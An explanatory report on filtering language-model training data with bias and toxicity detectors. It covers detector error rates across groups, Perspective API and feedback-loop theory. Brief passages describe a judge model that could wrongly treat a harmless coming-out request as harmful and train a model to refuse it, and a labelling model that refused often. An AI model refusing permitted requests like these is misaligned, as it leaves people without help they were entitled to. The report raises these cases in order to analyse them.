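# Cleaning training data with machine-learning bias detectors, and how a detector's own biases spread

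## What a bias detector is and how its labels change training data

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Most of this text comes from the web and includes insults and stereotypes, which the model may learn to reproduce. Many developers therefore run a bias detector over the corpus before training. The detector can be a word list, a trained classifier or another language model, and it scores each piece of text for toxicity, stereotypes, political slant or a similar property. Developers then delete, down-weight, label or rewrite the text that scores too high. But detectors make mistakes, and they make more of them on some groups' text than on others'. A developer who relies on a detector's labels can end up removing a group's text from the corpus while trying to protect that group. Whether cleaning makes the finished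 model less biased therefore has to be tested.

### Bias in the data, in the model and in the detector

"Bias" has several meanings here that need separate names. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) start from the definition by ISO, the international standards body, of bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. Data bias is a property of a corpus that, if nobody addresses it, leads to systems that work better for some groups than for others. Examples include stereotyped sentences and a shortage of text about one religion. Model bias appears in the trained system's outputs, for instance when a chatbot completes sentences about men with careers and sentences about women with housework. Data bias matters mainly because it may cause model bias, but the two are measured separately, and reducing one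 does not guarantee a reduction in the other.

Detector bias is a systematic difference between groups in how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in twenty harmless posts in standard English but one in five in a minority dialect. These errors are called false positives. The detector's overall accuracy may still look excellent if the dialect makes up little of the test set. Misses also count, because a detector that overlooks insults against one group leaves those insults in the corpus.

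Few commonly used detectors measure bias directly. Most score toxicity, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, defines in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity became a substitute for bias largely for practical reasons. Jigsaw offered a free tool that scored a line of text with one number. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that researchers kept using it because other researchers already did, and not necessarily because it was the most valid tool. They describe studies that set out to examine hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models but measured toxicity without noting the difference.

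Toxicity and social bias overlap, but either can occur without the other. A swearing match between two football fans is toxic but need not involve any social group, while "Nursing comes naturally to women" is polite but a stereotype. *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets* (2022) annotated a filtered set of 5,409 comments that Jigsaw had collected for toxicity research, and labelled 4,325 as biased and 1,084 as neutral towards every identity. Of Jigsaw's own labels, only the one for attacks on identity helped to find bias. A developer who filters on the general toxicity score is therefore removing text that only partly overlaps with biased text, and the size of the overlap depends on the corpus.

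### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list. Google researchers built C4, the web corpus behind the T5 language model, by dropping every document that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Such a list takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found the word "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, always referring to a female dog or some other animal. Some developers use a less strict rule. The makers of a small German-first model for phones, described in *From Data to Device* (2026), filter by ratio, so a document with an isolated profanity stays in.

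A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, picks up statistical patterns across a passage, and scores new text. The best-known example is Jigsaw's Perspective API, an online service that scores text sent by other programs. The open corpus Dolma comes with a lightweight classifier that, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Jigsaw's idea of toxicity has therefore reached corpora that Perspective never scored.

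The newest kind of detector is a language model with written instructions. Arnett and colleagues needed to clean a corpus of old books and newspapers in the public domain. A classifier built for the modern web did badly on it, giving high scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". So they wrote a prompt asking a model to rate each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The scale runs from 0, which includes text that mentions a stereotype objectively, to 3, for text that openly promotes hatred or the superiority of one group. The choice of model changed the labels. Compared with human ratings of about 15 passages, Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and refused most often, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to score too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest, so they used Llama.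 That is little evidence for judging a detector that then labelled two million samples in nine languages.

Large models are too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so developers often use a large model's labels to train a smaller classifier. Arnett and colleagues used about 640,000 of Llama's labels to train Celadon, a small classifier that can process text at scale. Celadon may also have learned any errors that Llama made consistently.

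### From human ratings to a threshold

Most classifiers are trained on a set of human judgements. The largest public set comes from Civil Comments, a news-site commenting platform that closed in 2017. Jigsaw supported the release of the platform's archive and arranged for the comments to be rated. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), about ten annotators rated each comment, and more than a hundred rated some. A comment's score is the share of its annotators who called it toxic, so three votes out of ten give 0.3. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) points out that the annotators saw each comment alone, without the remark it was answering.

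To train or test a detector, researchers usually convert that share into a yes-or-no label. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) sets the cutoff at 0.5. In its examples, "Who would read a book by a woman." scores 0.83 and is labelled toxic, while a question about why someone would assume that the nurses in a story were women scores 0.0 and is labelled non-toxic. This cutoff labels between 7 and 8 per cent of the archive as toxic. It also discards information, because a comment that split the raters evenly gets the same label as one they all condemned. The definition and the labels together form what can be called the bias standard, which a detector can at best reproduce.

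The classifier trained on such labels then gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, which is easy to misread. Hartmann and colleagues stress that a Perspective score does not correspond to how severe a text is, how many people would object to it, or how common toxicity is in the corpus. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent chance of toxicity in such a set, which is odds of 7 to 3. In a corpus where 8 per cent of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 8 to 92 instead of even, so the odds for the same text become (7/3) × (8/92), or about 0.2. Its chance of being toxic falls to roughly 17 per cent, which means about five out of six texts with that score would be harmless.

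Researchers have often used a threshold of 0.7 with Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies never reported theirs. No threshold is correct in itself, because a lower one catches more of the text the developer wants to catch but also produces more false positives, and a higher one does the reverse. The choice of threshold also complicates comparisons between detectors, since one that flags twice as much text as another will differ from it for that reason alone. *"You" Is Not Toxic* therefore runs its tests twice. Two recent language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, first answer the question that the human raters answered (very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic). They also rate comments from 0 to 100, and the researchers flag the highest-rated ones until they have flagged as many as the humans called toxic.

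### Perspective API and its closure

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, at first to help publishers, including the New York Times, moderate comments. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. It covers 18 languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a single multilingual model that works on characters instead of whole words, which helps with misspelled insults and mixtures of languages. Researchers adopted it widely. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 29 in which it filtered training data for language models.

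Its public definition describes a comment that is rude and also likely to make people leave, but annotators were told to apply the label if either condition was met, so the labels cover more than the definition suggests. The system scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that the published documentation leaves out, so a developer who submitted whole web pages would have received scores based only on their opening lines. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing each change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

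Perspective still operates as of early December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, offers no direct help with migration, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind as one reason for the closure. After the service ends, its labels will still affect the corpora that developers filtered with it and the classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data.

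### One sentence, five uses of a label

In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces false positives like this to the training set, in which most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the mention of an identity as evidence of abuse. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition on it. If the same sentence opened an ordinary blog post and a detector flagged it, a developer would have to decide what to do.

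Filtering deletes flagged text, and how much it deletes depends on the unit that the developer scores. A rule like C4's works on whole documents, so it removes the entire post, including the paragraphs about gardening, and the model learns nothing from it. If the developer later uses the same detector to grade the finished model, the loss will not show up in the grade. Hartmann and colleagues single out this circularity as a reason to use separate detectors for filtering and evaluation.

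Reweighting changes how much a document counts in training. Training adjusts a model to reduce the sum of *w* × (prediction error) over all documents, where *w* is a document's weight. Filtering sets *w* to zero. A developer who reweights may choose 0.5 for flagged text, or 2 for text by or about a group underrepresented in the corpus. In practice, this means showing the model some documents less often and others more than once. Reweighting can therefore reduce a group's presence in the training data or restore it. If the detector flags the blog post by mistake, the post stays in the corpus but has less influence on the model.

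Tagging keeps a post at full weight and adds the detector's verdict as a label. Google used Perspective to add toxicity markers to part of the training text for PaLM 2, a model it released in 2023. The idea is that a model that has learned what toxic text looks like can then be instructed to avoid it. Arnett and colleagues propose a similar method, which adds a content warning to passages with low scores. But a toxicity tag on "I am a gay man" is a false label. Such tags train the model to associate the words "gay man" with abuse, so a developer who later steers it away from tagged text also steers it away from those words.

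Arnett and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite the worst passages and putting the "detoxified" versions back into the corpus. This is attractive when old books are scarce, because deletion would lose text that is hard to replace. In this example, however, the model would have to repair a sentence that contains nothing offensive. It would most likely remove the adjective, leaving "I am a man", which would pass the detector.

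Counterfactual augmentation also alters text, but it adds the altered copies to the corpus and keeps the originals. A program finds words that denote a group and swaps them, so a corpus containing "I am a gay man" also gets "I am a straight man", and each group appears in similar contexts. This method requires a list of group terms, but no judgment about whether a sentence is offensive. These lists introduce their own errors. Görge and colleagues note that some published lists count "nurse" as a word for women. Swaps can also make text ungrammatical or false, as when "she" becomes "he" in a biography that mentions giving birth.

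Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and the label decides which of that text enters the training data. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a procedure for safety training. A model receives the company's safety policy with a request and writes several candidate answers, including its reasoning. A second language model, acting as judge, discards answers that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the remaining answers so that the reasoning reads as general deliberation, and the developers remove the policy before training on the result. If a request began "I am a gay man" and asked how to tell one's parents, a judge that wrongly classed it as harmful would discard the helpful answers and keep the refusals, and the new model would learn to refuse. Reflection reports no such error. In principle,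 the judge also offers some protection, because it is instructed to treat needless refusals as faults, which a plain toxicity filter cannot do.

### Bias that no single document contains

All of these detectors score one text at a time, so they miss much of the bias in data, which appears only across many texts. If a dataset contains a thousand short biographies of surgeons, all accurate and polite, and nine hundred are about men, every biography will score close to zero even though the set as a whole is imbalanced.

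Görge and colleagues sort types of data bias by where they can be measured. Hate speech, derogatory language, prejudice and explicit stereotypes appear in individual sentences. Representation bias, the unequal presence of social groups, appears only across a whole corpus, and measuring it requires counting the terms for each group and comparing the totals. Implicit stereotypes, where one group's words appear near certain concepts more often than another group's, also appear only at that scale, and finding them requires checking which words appear near each other. Their system uses a detector to find stereotyped sentences and a separate score to measure how evenly groups appear.

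The two levels interact. Görge and colleagues warn that reducing one type of data bias can raise or lower another, and filtering is one example. If a filter deletes enough posts that begin like the one above, gay men appear less often in the corpus, even though each remaining document looks as clean as before. Only comparing the corpus before and after filtering would reveal the change.

They also list the labels as a location of bias, but consider them less important for language models, which learn from raw text without labels. That is reasonable for language models but less so for the detector, a classifier that learns what counts as biased only from its labels.

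### Why developers clean data

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes toxicity filtering as an attempt to stop models from generating toxic text by removing such text from the training data. Developers typically do this last, after removing low-quality pages and duplicates. The survey also reports that detoxifying training data can marginalize minority dialects and mentions of minority identities.

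Openly released models are another reason to clean training data. A company that serves its model through its own website can place a second filter between the model and the user. Arnett and colleagues point out that developers lose this option once anyone can download the model, so safety work has to happen during training. They conclude that it should begin with the data.

The law is a third motive, at least in Europe. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text of that article of the EU AI Act. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The duty to examine data applies "especially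 where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", that is, where there is a feedback loop. The article does not prescribe filtering. It also requires data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider intends to use the system, and a careless filter could reduce bias but make the data less representative.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety rules already regulate, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

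### A recent developer's account

Reflection's report on Beam, an openly released model with 501 billion parameters, gives an example of current practice. The company started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. It then removed near-duplicates, applied simple rules about form and length, and finally ran a quality classifier. These steps reduced English web text outside the technical fields from about 101 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to 6.7 trillion. The classifier was built in a similar way to Celadon. A large model with a handwritten prompt labelled several hundred thousand documents, and a small model learned from the labels. To reweight the data by quality, the company also sorted English web text into twenty tiers, dropped the lowest eleven, and showed the model the best of the remaining text up to about twice.

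One of Reflection's findings is relevant to detector bias, although it concerns mathematics rather than people. The developers applied a standard set of web filters, at the usual thresholds, to technical text they had already judged good enough to train on. The filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of it. Their rules were tuned to ordinary prose and misclassified an unfamiliar kind of writing as bad, so the company gave each technical field its own filters. It could do so because it valued the technical text and had checked what the filters would discard.

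The report describes safety filtering much more briefly. Reflection removed duplicates to limit memorisation, filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The passage gives no threshold and no flag rate for any social group, and mentions no step aimed at stereotypes or the balance between groups. Reflection says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

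## What theory predicts for one filtering pass and for repeated rounds

Reflection's report gives no flag rates for social groups, although those rates determine how filtering changes the make-up of a corpus. With them, the effect of a single pass can be calculated by multiplication. Repeated rounds, in which filtered or machine-written text trains the next model or detector, are harder to analyse, and researchers have solved only simplified versions. Depending on the assumptions, a detector's bias can grow, stay within a limit or reverse.

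### One pass over a corpus

Suppose a group wrote a share *p* of the documents in a corpus, and a detector flags a share *F* of that group's documents. Filtering leaves the group with *p* × (1 − *F*) of the original total. To get its new share, divide by what all the groups have left:

new share = *p*(1 − *F*) ÷ (the sum of *p*(1 − *F*) over all groups)

If every group has the same flag rate, the shares stay as they were, however much text the developer deletes.

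A group's flag rate *F* combines correct and mistaken flags. Let *o* be the share of the group's texts that are objectionable, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of acceptable texts that it flags by mistake. Then *F* = *o* × *s* + (1 − *o*) × *f*. Most text is acceptable, so *f* usually affects *F* more than *s* does.

A hypothetical corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 1 per cent of them in a minority dialect and the rest in the mainstream one. In both groups, 5 per cent of texts are objectionable, and the detector catches 80 per cent of these. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of acceptable mainstream texts but 25 per cent of acceptable dialect texts. These figures are invented, but the higher rate of wrongful flags for dialect texts is realistic. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective over-flags African American English.

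| | Mainstream | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Objectionable texts removed | 39,600 | 400 |
| Innocent texts removed | 47,025 | 2,375 |
| Flag rate | 8.75% | 27.75% |
| Documents left | 903,375 | 7,225 |
| Objectionable texts left | 9,900 | 100 |
| Objectionable share of what is left | 1.10% | 1.38% |

Filtering cuts the objectionable share of the whole corpus from 5 per cent to 1.1 per cent. A developer who looked only at that figure would miss the loss of more than a quarter of the dialect text, which lowers the dialect's share of the corpus from 1 per cent to about 0.79 per cent. Six out of seven of the deleted dialect documents were not objectionable.

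Filtering also creates a link between dialect and objectionable content, as the last row of the table shows. Before filtering, dialect and mainstream texts were equally likely to be objectionable. Afterwards, a dialect text is about a quarter more likely to be objectionable than a mainstream one. The detector removed the same proportion of bad texts from both groups but a much larger proportion of the good dialect texts, so the bad texts it missed make up more of the dialect text that remains. Because language models learn from which things occur together, a model trained on the filtered corpus could learn this link, which the original corpus did not contain.

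That link depends on the assumption that the detector catches 80 per cent of objectionable texts in both groups. A detector that is too quick to flag dialect will probably catch more of the objectionable dialect texts as well. Filtering multiplies the odds that a text is objectionable by (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which is 0.21 for the mainstream texts and 0.27 for the dialect texts. If the detector caught more than about 84 per cent of the objectionable dialect texts, the surviving dialect text would be cleaner than the mainstream text, and the dialect's share of the corpus would fall slightly further. A biased detector can therefore make a group scarcer in the corpus while making it look better or worse than it did, and a developer can tell which has happened only from separate error rates for each group.

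A dialect's share can also fall without detector bias. If 10 per cent of the dialect texts had been objectionable and the detector had made errors at equal rates, the dialect would still have lost some of its share.

If the developer tags flagged text instead of removing it, the dialect loses no documents, but 27.75 per cent of its documents carry a warning tag, compared with 8.75 per cent of mainstream documents. If the developer removes flagged text, reweighting could restore the dialect's share of the data by counting each remaining dialect document about 1.26 times, but 1.38 per cent of the dialect text would still be objectionable.

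### What it takes to make a loop

If a classifier and its threshold stay fixed, a second run removes nothing, because every surviving text gets the same below-threshold score as before. The loss therefore does not grow with the number of times the developer cleans the corpus. However, a rule that drops the worst tenth of the corpus removes more text on every pass, and a prompted language model may give a different answer when run again on the same text.

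Using a different detector in each round can lower the dialect's share further. If five detectors with the error rates above filtered the corpus in turn and their mistakes were independent, the share would fall to about 0.31 per cent. Detectors trained on the same public labels tend to make the same mistakes, so the share would more likely end up between 0.31 per cent and the 0.79 per cent that a single detector leaves.

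The damage continues beyond that only if the output of one round alters the input of the next. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions such as lending and hiring, and sorted feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. A decision can change who turns up to be judged, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, how their case turns out, or which cases enter the data for the next model. The last, which they call the ML model feedback loop, fits filtering best. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, a model or detector trained on filtered text learns only from what an earlier detector let through. If earlier decisions do not affect the new training data, there is no such loop, even if the developer retrains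 every month.

A change in who uses a system can affect text data too. Pagan and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using it, so the company collects less of their speech, and the next version works worse for them. Similarly, people whose posts a moderation tool keeps deleting may leave a website, leaving less of their writing to scrape. In a simulated recommender system with 1,000 users, people who were not recommended an item left, and newcomers resembled those who stayed. One group shrank from 504 users to 89.

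Feedback loops can also correct errors. In another of their simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, but each recommendation produced accurate new data on what users clicked, and the error disappeared. This kind of correction depends on the loop bringing in evidence that can contradict the system. Filtering usually brings in no such evidence, because nobody looks at the deleted text again.

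### Retraining on a model's own output

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the clearest limit on how far a loop can drift. In the loop it studies, a model labels data, people post the results online, and the developer scrapes them to train the next version. No detector filters the data. Each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far.

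They track one bias statistic, such as the share of images of doctors and nurses that the model labels as nurses. The symbol δ stands for the most that retraining can move this statistic away from its value in the training data. If the data contain 70 per cent nurses and the model predicts 72 per cent, it is off by 2 percentage points. Their theorem states that the gap between the model's bias and the bias of the original human data never exceeds

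(*m* + *k*) ÷ *m* × δ

however many rounds follow. A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. After many rounds, a share *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*) of the training set consists of model labels. If the model's labels are off by *b*, the training set as a whole is off by *b* × *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*), and retraining adds at most δ. Growth stops when these two amounts add up to *b*, which happens when *b* equals the expression above.

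Suppose δ is 1 percentage point. If each round adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, the factor is 5 and the bias can drift by at most 5 points. With 2,500 of each, the factor is 2 and the limit is 2 points. Without any new human labels, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the drift.

The size of δ depends largely on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in healthcare, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse, and the next training set will contain more nurses than the last. A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses will be wrong about many individuals but will keep the proportions right.

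A toxicity detector with a threshold behaves like a model that always gives the most likely answer. Suppose raters called 60 per cent of the comments containing a certain phrase toxic, and the detector cannot distinguish those comments from the other 40 per cent. With a cutoff of 0.5, it flags every comment containing the phrase, and a successor trained on those labels would learn that the phrase is always toxic. Training the successor on the detector's scores instead of its yes-or-no labels would preserve the 60 per cent rate.

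Their experiments followed the formula fairly well. In an image classification task with an initial error close to zero, the share of images labelled "dog" moved by 0.8 points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Another task involved naming the people in photographs. For activities where about 70 per cent of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted 90 per cent. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 97 per cent with 80 per cent model labels, and 95 per cent with half. With a starting error of 20 points, the formula allows drift past 100 per cent, so it doesn't rule out any result here. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions drifted towards men.

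Their third test, on text, shows that drift does not always increase toxicity. They retrained GPT-2, a small language model, for 13 rounds on data in which the model wrote 80 per cent of the new sentence endings. When the model generated words partly at random, about 14.5 per cent of its endings scored as toxic throughout. When it searched for the most likely wording, that share fell to 11.5 per cent, although the figure for the human text was 23 per cent. The same models' use of quotation marks rose from 2.5 per text to 5.7, more than the formula allowed, so a developer who tracked only toxicity would have seen an improvement and missed this change.

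The theorem assumes that the human data keep their original bias, that δ does not grow as the training set grows, and that the inputs come from the same mix in every round, with only the labels changing. Filtering breaks the last assumption because it removes the inputs themselves, and removes more from some groups than from others.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, drop that condition. They build chains in which each classifier learns from its predecessor's labels and each generator learns from its predecessor's images. They also let a group's presence in the data shrink when the previous classifier treats it badly. On a dataset of celebrity faces, repeated generation and labelling together cut accuracy by 15 per cent and erased the minority group. They report that such chains can produce unfair results even from initially unbiased data. Drawing training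 batches with set proportions of each group reduced the harm.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a comparable test on a language model in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short professional biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times without a filter. One of their measures scores the gap between men and women in how often the model recognises the right occupation. When the model wrote each biography by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one, this score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Over the same rounds, the model got better at predicting its own training text, which developers often take as a good sign.

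The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. When the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then fell to 13.5, close to where it started. By then the model was also getting more occupations wrong, so part of the fall may reflect its general decline. Its score on a broad knowledge test dropped from 42 to 25 per cent, about what guessing would give. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before quality visibly fails. The first two rounds support this, but both problems appear together in the later ones.

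### Adding a curator to the loop

Developers usually let a detector, a judge model or a person choose which of a model's outputs to train on, as Reflection does with its safety answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this selection is repeated. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures for each request. The user chooses one to enlarge, and only enlarged pictures enter a dataset that others can train on.

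In their model, the generator produces *K* candidates and the curator picks one, with a probability that rises with a score called the reward. The next generator learns only from the picks. When *K* is very large, each round multiplies every text's frequency by *e* raised to the power of its reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward rises every round, by an amount that depends on how much the rewards still vary, until it reaches the highest value available. By then, only the texts that tie for the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the original data.

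A small preference compounds over repeated rounds. Suppose dialect texts make up 1 per cent of a model's output and the curator's scores give each one 0.8 times the weight of a mainstream text. The dialect share falls to 0.11 per cent after ten rounds and to about 0.01 per cent after twenty, even though the curator never rejected dialect outright and may have been selecting for some other quality.

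A detector with a fixed threshold is an abrupt version of the same process. If the new model reproduced the surviving text exactly, the detector would flag none of its output, and the loop would end after one round. Real models generalise from their training data, so some of their output crosses the threshold again and the detector removes it.

The experiment closest to accidental bias used small images from ten classes. Ferbach and colleagues had the generator produce 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier labelled with confidence. The rule did not mention any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became steadily more unequal. A text filter that favours whatever its classifier easily recognises as clean could have the same problem.

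Curation is also related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to earn high ratings while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. With very large *K*, *t* rounds of curation give the same result as that method with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. So a developer who repeatedly retrains on curated output is in effect weakening the penalty each round, possibly without meaning to.

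### Where a verified loop ends up

A curator's reward may or may not favour correct answers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a correct answer exists and studies how close a model gets to it through repeated filtering and retraining. The paper uses linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers, the true coefficients, from noisy data. A verifier has its own best estimate of these coefficients, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". It accepts or rejects each synthetic data point according to how well the point fits that estimate, and the model retrains on the accepted points. The verifier's bias is the distance from its knowledge center to the true coefficients.

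The main theorem shows that each round shrinks the model's expected distance from the knowledge center by a constant factor, apart from random noise, which fades if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The truth does not appear in the formula. A stricter verifier gets the model to the center faster but does not change where it ends up.

An invented example shows why such a loop can look successful. Suppose 5 per cent of a dialect's posts are abusive, the verifier's center is 8 per cent, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and that center. Every model then approaches 8 per cent, wherever it starts. A model that starts with a poor estimate of 12 per cent moves to 10, then 9, then 8.5, and its error falls from 7 points to about 3. A model that starts at 3 per cent moves to 5.5 in the first round, close to the true rate, but later rounds move it away again.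 A model that starts at 6 per cent gets worse in every round.

Yi and colleagues describe the same outcomes in general terms. An unbiased verifier brings lasting improvement, a strongly biased one makes the model worse, and a mildly biased one helps at first and then stops helping or does harm. They consider the mildly biased case the most realistic. The early gain comes from rejecting implausible points, which reduces random error, and that error is large when a model is trained on little data. A successful first round is therefore weak evidence that later rounds will help.

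Their experiments go beyond regression. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10 per cent that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard error score, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, against 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. They set a separate threshold for each group, keeping the best 10 per cent of each digit, because otherwise the digits that are easiest to draw would have taken over the training set. A small language model that summarised news articles also improved and then levelled off, but its verifier compared each summary with one written by a person, which no developer can do for a whole web corpus.

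For a bias detector, the knowledge center corresponds to the bias standard, meaning what the definition and the raters' labels count as biased. If the raters misread a dialect, even a loop that works perfectly will train the model to reproduce their misreading. The theory also assumes that a single right answer exists, and Yi and colleagues concede that natural language may not have one. In that case, "biased verifier" has no precise meaning, and the theorem predicts only that the model's outputs will come to match the verifier's judgments.

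### Curators who disagree

In practice, a bias standard comes from many raters who disagree. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues to curators who have different tastes and choose inconsistently. Without outside data, the loop still converges on the texts with the highest average appeal. A small minority of raters influences that average a little, but the model's output does not retain a share of text to suit them.

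They also show that the end point is sensitive to small differences in reward. Suppose two dialects earn the same reward, so both survive in their original proportions. If a slightly different group of raters scores one of them a little lower, that dialect eventually vanishes, even if the difference is too small to notice in any single comparison.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider curators who work against each other. Their motivating case is a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, but the mathematics covers any mixture of two standards. If the two groups' scores rise and fall together across the model's current output, the model still moves towards what the ordinary users want. If one group tends to reward what the other penalises, this is no longer guaranteed, and the users' average reward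 may swing back and forth or decline. For example, some raters may treat a reclaimed slur as friendly and others as abuse. Their scores will conflict on texts containing the word, even if they agree about nearly everything else.

### What fresh human data change

In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, new human labels keep the drift finite. Real data does the same in curated loops. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed real images into every round, the average reward still rose but then levelled off, and the ten classes kept roughly equal shares.

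In the dialect example, suppose each round's training data combine human text, 1 per cent of it in the dialect, with curated model output in which a dialect text has 0.8 times the weight of a mainstream one. If half the data are human text, the dialect's share settles at about 0.83 per cent. With one fifth human text it settles at about 0.56 per cent, and with none it goes to zero. Human text therefore reduces the loss but does not eliminate it, and it helps less if it has already been filtered. If the detector from the first example has cut the dialect to 0.79 per cent of the human text, the dialect's share in the half-human mixture settles at 0.66 per cent.

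Zhao and colleagues give a condition under which the loop has a single stable end point that small changes in the raters' scores cannot upset. The share of reference data must exceed 1 − 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of candidates the curator sees. This threshold rises with the number of candidates, from one half for two to three quarters for four. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a loop with less reference data could still be stable.

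Keeping the original data is not a substitute for adding new data when a selector is used. Earlier work had shown that a loop without selection remains stable if each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since. In a simple version where each round adds 200 points from a bell curve, the data keep about 99 per cent of their original variance, a measure of how spread out they are. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a selector that prefers points near a target, and the variance then shrinks towards zero even though all the original data are still there.

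This need not contradict the result with real images, because the two loops contain different amounts of real data. Ferbach and colleagues supply a constant fraction of real data in every round. In the loop that Qiao and colleagues study, the original data are half the total after one round, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after ninety-nine. The variance declines as a power law, so it falls quickly at first and then slowly. If the exponent were one half, for example, about a tenth of the variance would remain after a hundred rounds.

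They are concerned with hospitals and banks that can judge synthetic data only against their own records. A selector based on those records keeps data that resemble them and discards rare but genuine cases. A detector has a similar limitation if all its examples of acceptable writing come from one variety of English. The proof assumes that the selector favours a single point and that the data follow a bell curve, so it cannot give a rate of loss for text. But it does cast doubt on the idea that keeping the original corpus in the training mix prevents this kind of loss.

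Wei and Zhang show that when the two groups of curators want opposite things, adding real human data does not by itself guarantee that the model serves its users better than the real data alone would.

### When biased selection favours the group it targets

All the results so far suggest that bias in how data is selected carries through to the model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) describes conditions under which the opposite happens.

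In a simple example, a hiring manager interviews applicants with identical CVs. Within each race, equal numbers of applicants have a true productivity of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the interview reveals it. The manager hires white applicants whose productivity is at least 50, but Black applicants only if theirs is at least 70. The white hires average 65 and the Black hires 75. An algorithm trained on the hires' CVs, race and later productivity will therefore predict 65 for a white applicant and 75 for a Black one. The more biased the manager is against Black applicants, the more the algorithm favours them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

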